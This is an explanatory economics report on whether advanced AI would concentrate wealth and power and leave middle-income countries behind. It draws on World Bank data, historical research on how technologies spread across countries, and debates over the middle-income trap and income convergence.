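# Advanced AI and global stability: concentrated power and the position of middle-income countries

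## Middle-income countries, AGI and the argument in outline

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the economically valuable work people can do. No such system exists yet, but many economists and strategists expect one. A common argument among them is that AGI would make the world richer but concentrate wealth and technology in a few countries, sharpen the rivalry between great powers, and leave behind the populations of middle-income countries, where nearly three-quarters of humanity lives.

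### Which countries are middle-income

"Middle-income" is a category used by the World Bank, the international lender to developing countries. Each July 1 the Bank sorts economies by their gross national income (GNI) per person in the previous calendar year. GNI is everything a country's residents earn at home and abroad. The Bank converts it into US dollars using a method that smooths out short-term swings in exchange rates, and adjusts the thresholds every year for inflation. Under the current thresholds, available in Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026), a country is middle-income if its GNI per person in 2025 was between $1,176 and $14,375. A line at about $4,600 divides the group in two.

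| Income group | GNI per person, 2025 | Population, 2025 | Some large members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $1,175 or less | 0.77 billion | Democratic Republic of Congo, Sudan, Uganda |
| Lower-middle | $1,176 to $4,635 | 2.95 billion | India, Pakistan, Nigeria, Bangladesh, Egypt |
| Upper-middle | $4,636 to $14,375 | 3.08 billion | China, Indonesia, Brazil, Mexico, Philippines, Viet Nam, Türkiye |
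| High | More than $14,375 | About 1.4 billion | United States, Japan, Germany, South Korea |

Low- and middle-income countries have a combined population of about 6.8 billion, the figure given in the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), a book-length study of what AI means for developing countries. The Bank's population series, in FRED's *Population, Total for Low and Middle Income Countries* (2026), puts the 2025 total at 6.79 billion, which is 83 percent of humanity by the count in Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Bank Calls on Developing Countries to Embrace AI for Better Governance*. Polity's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), a summary of the study on a South African news site, wrongly gives 5.6 billion. That figure seems to be left over from an older text, since the series was last near 5.6 billion in 2009. Middle-income countries alone had 6.02 billion people in 2025,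 according to FRED's *Population, Total for Middle Income Countries* (2026). FRED's *Population, Total for Upper Middle Income Countries* (2026) puts 3.08 billion of them in the upper group, which leaves 2.95 billion in the lower.

Countries cross the income thresholds for different reasons. According to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why* (2026), five countries moved from lower-middle to upper-middle income in July 2026, one moved from low to lower-middle, and none moved down. Viet Nam rose because of exports, which grew by more than 15 percent in both 2024 and 2025. Jordan rose because its statisticians revised the national accounts and found the economy nearly 10 percent larger than they had thought. Togo rose mainly because a census lowered its population estimate, which raised its estimated income per person. The classification helps determine which countries can borrow on easy terms,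 but it measures only average income.

China is an upper-middle-income country, but it is also one of the two countries that lead in AI. People who argue that AGI would leave middle-income countries behind generally mean the others, which together have about 4.6 billion inhabitants.

A "middle power" is a country with real economic or diplomatic weight, other than the United States or China. Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia are middle powers that the World Bank classes as high-income. India, Brazil and Indonesia are both middle powers and middle-income countries, while Bolivia and Laos are only middle-income. The distinction matters because a policy that suits Canada, which can pay for its own data centres, may be of little use to Bolivia.

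### AGI and the terms around it

Definitions of AGI differ on whether it includes capable robots, and this difference bears directly on poorer countries. The definition above includes them. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho uses a narrower definition, under which AGI arrives when the leading models perform as well as any human across a wide range of cognitive tasks. A system could meet that definition and still be unable to sew a shirt or harvest rice. AGI in this narrower sense threatens call centres and software firms first, and factories and farms only once capable robots exist as well.

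Frontier AI means the most capable models existing at a given time, so a frontier model of 2024 is an ordinary one now. Training such a model takes a great deal of compute, the processing power that comes from chips and data centres, and running it takes further compute each time somebody asks it a question. Some developers publish open-weight models, whose internal numerical values anyone may download and adapt. A country that uses one avoids the cost of training but still has to pay to run the model for millions of users, which, as the World Bank points out, depends on chips and cloud services that the major powers largely control.

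Economists often class AI as a general-purpose technology, alongside steam power, electricity, computers and the internet. The World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence for Development* uses the criteria that the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg proposed in 1995: such a technology spreads across the whole economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. A country can benefit from one without inventing it, although the steam engine took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries.

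Convergence is the narrowing of income gaps between countries, measured here as ratios, and divergence is their widening. Britain and India diverged over two centuries. By the World Bank's figures, Britain was roughly four times richer per person at the start of the Industrial Revolution and ten times richer by the end of the 20th century. A hypothetical economy with an income of $12,000 per person that grows by 5 percent adds $600, while one with $100,000 that grows by 2 percent adds $2,000. The poorer economy is converging even though the difference in dollars has widened. The ratio between these two incomes is realistic, since the Bank expects income per person in developing economies to be only 12 percent of that in advanced ones, according to Daily FT's *World Bank: One in four developing economies poorer than in 2019*.

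As of December 2026, AI falls short of AGI but already does a good deal of skilled work. Within a few years it has gone from making predictions to generating text and images, and then to working as "agents", systems that plan and carry out a series of steps on their own. The strongest agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has proved mathematical results that people had been unable to prove for decades. It writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. More than a billion people use it. It is weaker at open-ended professional work, where it tends to stop at a first attempt and has trouble identifying the findings that matter. It also still presents some guesses as facts. People still do most of the world's manual work.

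### The argument as five claims

Few authors make the whole argument in one place. Carvalho comes close, though he calls his version a "tail risk", meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome. He also allows that AI might bring abundance and unprecedented freedom. The whole argument has five steps.

1. AGI raises output. Software that can do people's work adds to the supply of labour, and a company can copy software far faster than a society can raise and train workers. Some economists expect a much larger effect. Carvalho cites a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones in which AI that automates the production of new ideas would bring infinite income per person in finite time.

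2. The gains go first to the owners of models, chips and capital. When a machine takes over a task, the money that used to pay a wage goes to whoever owns the machine. Because nearly every business needs cognitive work, Carvalho reasons, the leading AI companies would come to control a large part of the world's cognitive labour force. The World Bank sees early signs of a shift from labour to capital: in European Union regions with more AI patenting, the share of income that goes to workers tends to fall.

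3. Those owners sit in a few countries. Most of the leading listed AI companies have their headquarters in the United States or China. They can serve customers anywhere through the cloud, so distance gives a local competitor little protection.

4. Rivalry makes these countries restrict access and take risks. A government that regards AI as a source of military and economic strength has reasons to keep it from rivals, and control over chips or data centres gives it the means. It also has reasons to hurry. In Carvalho's scenario, governments under geopolitical pressure exempt AI companies from ordinary rules so that they can move faster, and then draw them into the security state. The companies could then do the equivalent of calling a national strike in a foreign country, by denying it applications on which its economy depends.

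5. Middle-income countries lose the labour advantage on which they grew, without the leaders' revenue to soften the loss. Call centres and back offices created jobs in India and the Philippines because educated people there would work for less than their counterparts in rich countries. Factories moved to poorer countries for a similar reason. If AI and robots do the work more cheaply still, low wages attract nobody. The leading countries could tax the profits of AI companies and compensate their own displaced workers, whereas a government in Manila has little claim on profits that arise in California.

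Writers on the subject accept different parts of this argument. Carvalho questions the first claim, arguing that without the right policies AI may not cause a surge in growth at all, and that total output could shrink if machines replace people and human skills decay. He also argues that how concentrated ownership becomes depends on how hard and costly it is to catch up with the frontier models. If AGI turns out to be cheap to build and run, the second and third claims are much weaker.

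The World Bank accepts that a few companies in a few countries control the most advanced AI, and it warns that outsourcing work is under pressure. But it is hopeful about developing countries, for reasons that count against the fifth claim. These countries have too few doctors, agricultural advisers and skilled officials, and training more can take generations. AI could supply some of that expertise within a decade. Adapting an existing model to a country's own languages and problems costs far less than building one, so on this view developing countries benefit from the concentration of development because others have already paid to build the models. And because more people in poorer countries work with their hands, fewer of them hold jobs that today's AI could take over. That last reason holds for current AI but would weaken under AGI in the broad sense, with capable robots.

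### Three kinds of loss, and two kinds of inequality

A country can be "left behind" in at least three ways. It suffers an absolute loss if its people become poorer, and a relative loss if they grow richer but more slowly than people in the leading countries. It loses influence if it has less say over its own affairs or over other countries' decisions, whatever happens to its income.

World Bank growth estimates help to separate the first two. In the Bank's most optimistic scenario, AI raises potential growth (the pace an economy can sustain) during the 2020s from 1.2 to 3.6 percent a year in advanced economies and from 4.1 to 4.9 percent in developing ones. Neither group suffers an absolute loss on average. Developing economies still catch up with advanced ones, but more slowly, because their lead in growth shrinks from 2.9 percentage points to 1.3. If those rates lasted, which the Bank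 does not assume, developing economies would take about 56 years to double their output relative to advanced economies, compared with about 25 years at the old rates. These rates are for total output, and because population grows faster in developing countries, their lead in growth of income per person is smaller, which brings a relative loss closer.

Influence can change independently of both. If a country's banks and hospitals come to run on a foreign AI model and work better as a result, its income rises, but the supplier's government also gains power to make demands on it. The foreword to the Bank's study raises the related possibility that powerful nations could force poorer countries to choose between rival AI systems. India, Indonesia and Nigeria, which owe part of their standing to their large populations, may also lose influence. Carvalho expects that with sufficiently capable AI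 and robots, neither production nor military strength would depend on population size.

All of this concerns whole countries, and national averages can hide large differences within them. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) lists wider gaps between countries and greater inequality within them as separate dangers, and the two need not move together. AI might raise average income faster in India than in the United States, narrowing the gap between them, while the gains went to the owners of Indian software firms and former call-centre workers took worse jobs. On a smaller scale, an AI assistant on WhatsApp gave small-business owners in Kenya advice on stock, customers and marketing. Only the businesses that were already doing well benefited, because their owners were better at choosing which advice to follow and carrying it out.

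## How steam, electricity and the internet spread, 1780 to 2010

The argument that AGI would leave middle-income countries behind relies heavily on the example of the Industrial Revolution. From about 1780, steam power and machine production raised incomes in Britain and then in a small group of other countries, while most of the world fell behind. The World Bank estimates that Britain's income per person grew from four times India's to ten times India's. Over some 220 years, Britain needed to grow only about 0.4 percentage points a year faster than India to widen the gap that much.

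### How far incomes diverged

Most poor countries have no national accounts from before the middle of the 20th century. In *Divergence, Big Time* (1997), Lant Pritchett therefore estimated the lowest income a country could have had in 1870. He put it at $250 per person a year, in 1985 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries. Nobody has recorded a population living below that level for long. Pritchett estimated that people with this income would eat about 1,600 calories a day, an average otherwise seen mostly during famines and similar catastrophes. Child mortality would also be high enough to make the population shrink, but populations were growing in 1870.

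The $250 floor on income per person in 1870 is enough to show that incomes diverged. Income per person in the United States grew about fourfold between 1870 and 1960. Any country that matched this growth from at least $250 would have reached at least $1,000 by 1960, but 42 of the 125 countries with data were still below that, so they must have grown more slowly. Pritchett estimated that the richest country had 8.7 times the income per person of the poorest in 1870, 38.5 times in 1960 and 45.2 times in 1990. If the poorest country in 1870 had more than $250, the gap was smaller then and has widened more than these estimates show.

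Comparing only the richest and poorest countries exaggerates how far the typical country fell behind. Average income in 17 rich industrial countries was 2.4 times the average elsewhere in 1870 and 4.5 times in 1990. Most of the other countries grew richer, but more slowly than the rich group. By Pritchett's estimates, average income more than quadrupled outside the rich group over the period and rose more than eightfold within it. Some countries barely grew. Ethiopia's income per person in 1960 was $257, just above the subsistence floor. India's grew by about 0.3 percent a year from 1870 to 1960, a fifth of the average rate in the rich countries.

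Incomes converged within the rich group. The five richest of the 17 countries in 1870 grew the slowest over the next 90 years, and Japan, the poorest, was among the fastest. But Pritchett cautions that choosing countries because they are rich today almost guarantees this result. That selection leaves out Argentina, which was once rich and fell behind.

Historians disagree about how large the gap was before industrialisation. Pritchett cites the economic historian Paul Bairoch, who argued that today's rich and poor countries had almost equal incomes as late as 1800, which would mean that nearly all of the modern gap opened after that. Project Syndicate's *In Search of Convergence* puts the richest country of 1776, probably the Netherlands, at about four times the income of the poorest. That figure and the fourfold figure for Britain and India imply that part of the gap is older. On either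 account, rich countries grew faster than poor ones for about 200 years. The trend reversed in recent decades, helped in some countries by exports.

### When technologies arrived

One possible explanation is that new technology reached poor countries late. Comin and Hobijn (2010) estimated the delay in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, using data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. The technologies include steamships, railways, the telegraph, electricity, cars, personal computers and the internet. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

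Statistics on a technology often begin years after it arrives, so the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn inferred the date from the way its use grew. Leaving aside adjustments for income, their method assumes that use follows this curve:

log of use = a + b·t + c·ln(t − τ − D)

Here t is the year, τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag. The last term rises steeply just after adoption and then flattens. Ten years after adoption it adds about c × 10 percent a year to use, and after 100 years only c × 1 percent. If use is still rising steeply in one country and has levelled off in another with similar income growth, the first country probably started later. Comin and Hobijn estimated b and c from American data, then found the lag that best fitted each other country. For steam and motor ships, the estimated adoption dates were 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901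 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. These dates are inferred from the pattern of use, so a steamship may well have docked in Nigeria long before 1959.

The method fails fairly often. In a 2008 draft that put the average lag at 47 years, Comin and Hobijn had enough data for 1,278 country-technology pairs. They discarded about a third of the estimates, most of them because the curve implied adoption more than ten years before the technology existed. Usable data are scarcest for old technologies in poor countries, so the study probably understates how long those countries waited.

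The lag between a technology's invention and its adoption shortened throughout the period, on average by 4.3 years for each decade later the technology was invented. Half the countries in the sample took roughly a century to adopt steamships and railways, but less than 15 years to adopt personal computers and the internet. The World Bank reports a similar decline for lower-income countries alone, from about 80 years for the steam engine to 40 for electricity and 20 for the internet. The acceleration began long before digital technology, so the rapid arrival of AI looks like the continuation of an old trend.

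Some countries caught up in income as they began adopting technologies sooner after their invention. Japan adopted steamships about as late as Latin America did, and in 1870 its income per person was 42 percent of the average in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It adopted later 19th-century inventions about as quickly as other OECD members, and by 1980 its income per person was 26 percent above the average. Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan often took longer than sub-Saharan Africa to adopt technologies invented before 1950, but they adopted newer ones about as fast as rich countries. Latin America, by contrast, adopted technologies faster than average before 1950 and more slowly than average afterwards.

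Comin and Hobijn estimated how much adoption lags could contribute to income differences between countries. They assumed that a country with a longer lag uses correspondingly older technology, so each extra year of delay lowers its income by about 2 percent, roughly the annual growth of incomes at the frontier. By this estimate, lags account for at least a quarter of the income differences. The calculation assumes that lags lower incomes, and it cannot rule out that poverty itself delayed adoption.

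The same reasoning helps explain why a gap opened after 1800. If the frontier grows at a rate g and a follower is D years behind, the leader's income is e^(gD) times the follower's. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) estimates that in 1820 non-Western countries adopted technologies about 42 years later than Western countries (a group that includes Japan). Before the Industrial Revolution, when the frontier grew by about 0.2 percent a year, a 42-year delay made the leader's income only 9 percent higher than the follower's. Once the frontier grew by 2 percent a year, the same delay made it 2.3 times as high. In the paper's simulation, which held all adoption patterns at their pre-industrial levels, faster frontier growth alone was enough to double the gap by 2000.

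### How widely countries used them

In many places, income gaps did not narrow as expected when adoption lags shortened. Sub-Saharan Africa adopted the telegraph 30 years later than the average country and the most recent technologies only one or two years later, yet most of the region stayed poor. An adoption lag measures only the time until a technology arrives, not how many people and businesses go on to use it.

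Suppose a technology adds 30 percent to output when the whole economy uses it. The leading country reaches 80 percent use and gains 24 percent. One follower adopts the technology 20 years late but also reaches 80 percent use, so it eventually closes the gap. Another follower adopts at once but stays at 20 percent use and gains only 6 percent, so the leader remains 17 percent richer. If each country received its full gain as soon as it adopted the technology, the second follower would have lost more output in total than the first after about 27 years.

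The difference grows if a similar technology appears every 20 years. The late follower is always one technology behind, so the leader stays 24 percent richer. The follower with low use falls further behind with each technology, and after five the leader is 2.2 times as rich.

Comin and Mestieri separated the effect of adoption lags from that of intensity of use in data on 25 technologies and 139 countries. In the curve above, a longer lag D shifts a country's path to the right, and less intensive use lowers the whole path through the constant a. They compared each country's intensity of use with the Western average, after allowing for income.

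| Technology | Invented | Average adoption lag, years | Average intensity of use (Western average = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical spindles | 1779 | 130 | 83 |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 | 75 |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 69 | 72 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 34 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 48 |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47 |

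These averages from Comin and Mestieri include the Western countries in each sample, so the gap between the West and the rest is wider than the last column suggests. In their fitted trends, non-Western countries lagged Western ones by about 42 years in adopting a technology invented in 1820, and used it 55 percent as intensively. For a technology invented in 1983, the lag had shrunk to three or four years, but intensity of use had fallen to 24 percent of the Western level.

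Comin and Mestieri fed these trends into a growth model to estimate the incomes they would produce. The West had 1.9 times the income per person of the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000, so the gap widened by a factor of 3.9. In the model it widened by a factor of 2.95, which they describe as 75 percent of the actual increase. In a 2013 draft, they had put the share at 80 percent.

Adoption lags produced about half of the divergence in incomes between Western and non-Western countries in the 19th century. In the 20th century, shorter lags pulled incomes together, while growing differences in how intensively countries used technology pushed them apart. Comin and Mestieri (2018) kept this conclusion in the published article. In their model, if non-Western countries had maintained their pre-industrial intensity of use, the income ratio in 2000 would have been almost the same as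 in 1820.

The 75 percent figure depends on several assumptions. People in poor countries buy fewer cars partly because they are poor, and the main estimate assumes that demand for a technology rises in proportion to income. When Comin and Mestieri let demand rise faster than income, as it did in the United States, Britain and France, the explained share fell to 67 percent. As the table shows, the average gap in use was also wider for cars and telephones than for computers and the internet, so most of the widening may have come with the inventions of the late 19th century.

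Comin and Mestieri did not find out why the difference in use grew. The growth did not depend on how much capital a technology required or on whether it was a general-purpose technology. Geographic differences between countries have hardly changed over 200 years, and differences in the quality of institutions have narrowed, so neither is an obvious cause. This is a large gap in the historical case, because a government that wants to avoid the pattern cannot learn how from these data.

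In an earlier study, *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that differences between countries in the use of a typical technology shrank by about 4 percent a year, and three times faster for technologies developed since 1925 than for older ones. This finding and Comin and Mestieri's can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Differences in use shrink as late adopters catch up with early ones, but countries can still settle at different levels, and Comin and Mestieri's measure of intensity captures that lasting difference.

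More recent evidence suggests that the pattern may be changing. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), a working paper for the UN's World Intellectual Property Organization, extended the data to 31 technologies. It also found a widening gap in intensity for inventions before 1990. For second-, third- and fourth-generation mobile networks the gap narrowed, and developing countries scored 110, 98 and 135 percent of the advanced-economy level, after allowing for income. But the data for these networks count everyone within reach of a signal, whether or not they own a phone, and the estimates cover only 23 to 43 countries per network. For the internet, where the data count users, developing countries remained at 44 percent. The mobile results therefore show that infrastructure can spread evenly, but they are weaker evidence about use.

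### Whether invention or wide use made countries powerful

Wide use may also have decided which of the leading countries came out ahead. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues, against a common view, that general-purpose technologies matter more to a country's rise than inventing and dominating the most important new industries, such as cotton textiles, chemicals or electronics. In his account, these technologies pay off over decades as ordinary businesses across the economy adopt them. The advantage then goes to the country that trains large numbers of competent engineers and technicians, even if another country has the best scientists.

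Ding tests this on three industrial revolutions. In the first, Britain pulled ahead of France, despite France's excellent scientists, because Britain had more mechanics who could build and maintain iron machinery in many trades. In the second, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy by spreading machine tools and standardised parts through its factories. In the third, Japan took large shares of the consumer electronics and memory chip markets in the 1980s, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. It did not, Ding argues, because American businesses adopted computers more widely, helped by a larger supply of software engineers.

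The World Bank similarly concludes that the developing countries that gained most from earlier general-purpose technologies had the infrastructure, skills and institutions to apply them, though they had not always invented them. Japan and the four smaller East Asian economies fit this view, since they caught up largely by using technologies that others had invented.

But three cases are a small sample, and each has other possible explanations. The United States also had a vast domestic market and abundant natural resources, and Japan's growth slowed after a crash in share and property prices. The effects of invention and wide use are also hard to separate. Comin and Hobijn point out that most of the major technologies of the past two centuries came from Britain or the United States, and these two countries also adopted new technologies much faster than the rest of the world.

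Ding's theory is also about competition among countries that were already strong. India under British rule had little freedom to set up technical colleges or protect new industries, so its poor record in the 19th century is a weak test of what an independent country can achieve by spreading a technology widely. An inventor may also gain in ways that growth figures miss, such as by charging high prices for a time or refusing to supply a rival. Ding's argument is most useful to middle-income countries as evidence that missing out on invention need not rule out success, but it offers less evidence that they can get a technology widely used.

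### What AI would have to change

AI has already reached many poorer countries within months, but to narrow income gaps they would have to use it about as intensively as the leaders do. The World Bank expects intensive use to depend on reliable electricity and internet access, good schools, strong institutions and data in local languages, all of which developing countries often lack. AI might ease the shortage of skills. A business that bought a computer in 1980 often needed a programmer to get much out of it, whereas an AI system takes instructions in everyday language and can explain how to use it. If a shortage of skills kept the use of earlier technologies low in poorer countries, AI could spread more evenly, but if the cause was unreliable power or a lack of customers with money to spend, those countries would probably use AI less too.

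AI could also break the pattern in a way that hurts poorer countries, because a short delay that hardly mattered for the internet could leave them far behind with AGI. Suppose AGI raised growth at the frontier to 20 percent a year, a rate no large economy has sustained. By the formula above, the leader would then be 2.7 times as rich as a follower five years behind. That is a larger gap than a 42-year delay produces at 2 percent growth.

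Finally, lags could lengthen again if the owners of AI withheld it. A railway company that had bought a locomotive could keep running it after falling out with the manufacturer, but a business that uses AI through a foreign data centre can lose access overnight. Open-weight models are more like the locomotive, because a country can keep running them if it has the chips and electricity. Ding's account depends on followers being able to obtain what the leaders invent, so it would give middle-income countries little reassurance if they could not get the most capable systems.

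## How poorer countries caught up, and where they stalled, 1950 to 2020

In 1950 income per person in the United States was 17 times India's, after allowing for price differences, and by 1990 it was nearly 30 times. By 2017 the ratio had fallen to 9, as Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian report in *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence* (2021). South Korea went much further. Its income per person rose from less than $1,200 in 1960 to about $33,000 in 2023, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2024*. Both countries used technology invented elsewhere, and both exported to richer countries, where similar workers earned far more. South Korea exported manufactured goods, while India's best-known exports were services.

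### From farms to export factories

A poor country can raise its output by moving people from farms, where an extra worker often adds little, into factories. Suppose a country has 80 farm workers who each produce $1,000 of goods a year and 20 factory workers who each produce $4,000, for a total of $160,000. If 20 farm workers move to factories, output rises to $220,000, a gain of 38 percent, even though neither farms nor factories have become more productive. Factories also tend to improve faster than the rest of the economy. Rodrik (2015), in *Premature Deindustrialization*, notes that productivity in organised manufacturing tends to catch up with the world's best whatever a country's other characteristics.

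New factories need customers, and a country of poor farmers has few. Exporting gives them customers abroad. In the 1960s South Korea exported textiles, plywood and wigs, which took many workers and little machinery to make. Foreigners bought them because they were cheap, and the dollars from these sales helped Korean companies buy machines and licences.

The next step was to learn to make more complicated products. In the 1970s and 1980s the South Korean government gave companies tax credits for the royalties they paid on foreign technology, and family-owned conglomerates copied mainly from Japan. In one contract, the Japanese electronics company NEC agreed to give a Samsung company drawings, specifications and other technical documents on request. As Korean companies caught up, their Japanese suppliers became less willing to help, and the government began to support original research instead.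 The government also set targets and raised budgets for training engineers and managers. According to the World Bank, a Korean worker produced 20 percent as much as an American in 1980 and more than 60 percent as much in 2019.

China relied more on foreign companies. *An East Asian Renaissance* (Gill and Kharas, 2007) describes Dongguan, which in 1978 was a group of villages and small towns near Hong Kong. Its 400,000 people lived mainly from fishing and farming. Companies from Hong Kong and Taiwan built factories there because land and labour were cheap. By 2004 Dongguan had nearly 7 million inhabitants, more than 5 million of them migrants, and one of its plants made over 30 percent of the world's magnetic recording heads for hard drives. The city's exports, at more than $35 billion, were over twice its GDP because the factories assembled imported parts. Imports came to nearly $30 billion.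 Foreign companies had invested over $15 billion, but Gill and Kharas think the companies' technical knowledge and relations with customers mattered more than the money.

This kind of growth depletes its own source. In the example above, the gain from moving workers off farms ends when few are left there, and employers have to raise wages to attract the last of them. Dongguan's factories were already reporting worker shortages by the mid-2000s.

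### Selling services from India and the Philippines

India's software industry drew on a different group of workers, hiring graduates. In the 1970s and 1980s Indian companies sent programmers abroad to work in their clients' offices. Satellite links, and later undersea cables, let the programmers work from India. The American chipmaker Texas Instruments opened a design office in Bangalore in 1985 with its own satellite connection. In the late 1990s businesses around the world needed people to check old programs for the "year 2000 bug", an error expected in many computers because they stored years as two digits. That work introduced many clients to Indian suppliers, who later ran whole computer systems for them.

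Western companies also moved call-centre and back-office work abroad, a practice known as business process outsourcing. India and the Philippines attracted much of it because they had many English-speaking graduates who worked for low pay. The Philippines specialised in answering calls from American customers. These exporters need electricity and a good data connection but no port and little machinery, so bad roads and slow customs offices hinder them less than they hinder factories.

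But these industries employ few people. In 2020 they employed a little over 4 million people in India, around 1 percent of the workforce, and about 1.3 million in the Philippines, around 3 percent. Their salaries support other jobs, such as those in construction and restaurants, but those jobs depend on the exports continuing. Rodrik doubts that services can replace factories as a route out of poverty. Services that sell well abroad, such as software and finance, mostly need highly skilled workers, whereas poorer countries have an abundance of unskilled ones. Most other services either improve slowly or have only local customers, so they cannot grow much faster than local incomes.

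### The middle-income trap

Some countries grew quickly for a while and then stopped catching up. In 2007 Gill and Kharas, then economists at the World Bank, suggested why. As a country's wages rise, poorer countries undercut it in established industries such as clothing, but it cannot yet match rich countries in industries where technology is changing quickly. They argued that middle-income countries had therefore grown more slowly than both poor and rich ones. This became known as the "middle-income trap", though Gill and Kharas thought countries could escape it, as South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore had by becoming rich. They advised others to compete in both kinds of industry at once. In *The middle-income trap turns ten* (2015), they wrote that they should have paid more attention to ageing populations, entrepreneurship and outside institutions.

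The World Bank restated the idea in its 2024 report. Growth typically slows when a country's income per person reaches about 11 percent of the American level, or roughly $8,000. By then, further investment in machines and buildings brings smaller returns. If middle-income countries differed from the United States only in their capital and their workers' education, their output per worker would be 71 percent of the American level, but it is 21 percent. Most of the gap therefore comes from how well they use their capital and workers, which fits the earlier evidence that poorer countries use technologies less intensively. The Bank recommends that countries first invest, then bring in foreign technology and spread it widely, and only later try to invent.

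Brazil is its main example of a country that tried to invent too soon. In 2001 the government put a 10 percent tax on payments for foreign intellectual property and used the revenue to subsidise research at home. Patent applications rose, but the patents were of poor quality. A Brazilian worker produced 40 percent as much as an American in 1980 and only 25 percent as much in 2018. But the tax cannot explain most of Brazil's trouble, because income per person had stagnated for two decades before the tax took effect.

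The World Bank's strongest evidence for a trap is that only 34 middle-income economies became high-income between 1990 and 2024, with a combined population of less than 250 million. More than a third of them benefited from joining the European Union or from other special circumstances (World Bank, 2024). *The Middle-Income Trap and East Asian Miracle Lessons* cites an earlier World Bank count, which found that 13 of the 101 economies that were middle-income in 1960 had become high-income by 2008.

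These counts show that few countries became rich, but they are weak evidence that anything special happens at middle income. The World Bank's income line rises only with inflation, so a country can cross it while falling further behind the United States, or catch up quickly for decades without reaching it. The population figure also depends heavily on China, which has more than five times as many people as the 34 economies combined and was still just below the line.

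### Whether middle-income countries really get stuck

Pritchett and Summers (2013), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, offer the simpler explanation that very fast growth rarely lasts, at any level of income. If one country grows a percentage point faster than another in one decade, it grows on average only 0.2 to 0.4 points faster in the next. They found 28 periods since the 1950s in which a country's income per person grew by more than 6 percent a year. The median length was nine years, though their method could not detect a period shorter than eight. Growth then typically fell to 2.1 percent, close to the world average. South Korea's period lasted 29 years, Taiwan's 32 and China's at least 33, so the countries most often held up as models are extreme exceptions. Brazil was closer to the usual pattern, with growth of 5.2 percent a year from 1967 to 1980 and none over the next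 22 years.

Pritchett and Summers also tested the middle-income trap. They estimated the yearly chance that growth would drop sharply in a country with China's 2011 income. At an average growth rate, the chance was 4.5 percent, and it would rise to only 5.7 percent at an income of $20,000 per person. For a country with both China's 2011 income and its growth rate, the chance was 14.4 percent. Fast growth was a much better warning of a slowdown than middle income was. These estimates do not explain why growth fades, and Pritchett and Summers admit that they are more confident that it will fade than about how or when.

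Patel and colleagues go further and argue that middle income has been "more trampoline than trap". They compared average growth in three groups of countries, leaving out oil producers and countries with fewer than a million people. They counted a country as middle-income if its income per person was between about 8 and 34 percent of the US level, so their middle-income group differs from the World Bank's.

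| Average growth of income per person, % a year | 1960s | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Middle-income | 3.0 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| High-income | 3.5 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 |

Rich countries grew fastest for four decades, and then poorer countries began to grow faster. This was partly because fewer countries went through a decade of falling income. Income per person fell over the 1980s in 41 percent of middle-income countries, but over the 2000s it fell in none of them.

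The table supports convergence better than it supports the idea of a middle-income trampoline. Patel and colleagues conclude that middle-income countries have grown faster than all others since the mid-1980s, but they measure growth from each starting year up to 2019, so the fast growth of the 2000s raises every average. When growth is measured decade by decade, middle-income countries clearly led only in the 2000s. Their annual growth advantage over rich countries then shrank from 2.9 percentage points to 0.6. A country doubles its income relative to rich countries in about 24 years at the first rate and about 110 years at the second. Middle-income countries can therefore be catching up on average while very few of them become rich within a lifetime.

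On average across all countries, catching up was slow even in the good years. Patel and colleagues calculate that at the average pace from 2000 to 2019, a poorer country would take about 170 years to close half the gap. They measure the gap as a ratio, on a logarithmic scale, so closing half of it means, for example, rising from one-ninth of rich-country income to one-third. Kremer, Willis and You (2021), in *Converging to Convergence*, found a similar turnaround over ten-year periods. Incomes diverged by 0.5 percent a year between 1985 and 1995 and converged by 0.7 percent a year between 2005 and 2015, a pace that would halve the gap in about a century. Faster growth in poorer countries and slower growth in rich ones both contributed to the turnaround.

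Kremer and colleagues looked for an explanation in policies and institutions. Of 20 measures they could compare over time, such as schooling and the quality of government, 17 became more alike across countries, and most moved towards the values typical of rich countries. But many of the measures that had predicted growth in the 1980s and 1990s no longer did so. Countries with stronger political rights grew faster from 1985 to 1995, for instance, but by 2005 to 2015 the link had almost disappeared. So it is hard to say which reforms helped, or whether any of them caused the convergence. Kremer and colleagues allow that the convergence could be a "blip", perhaps caused by high commodity prices, though it persists when they leave out resource-rich countries.

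Events since 2019 make the blip look more likely. Fortune (2026) reports, based on the World Bank's June forecasts, that the world economy is heading for its worst decade of growth since the 1960s. Gill, one of the two economists who coined the term "middle-income trap", told reporters that nearly half of developing economies had failed to narrow the income gap since 2019 (a relative loss), according to BusinessDay. The World Bank (2026) found in January that a quarter of developing economies were still poorer than in 2019 (an absolute loss).

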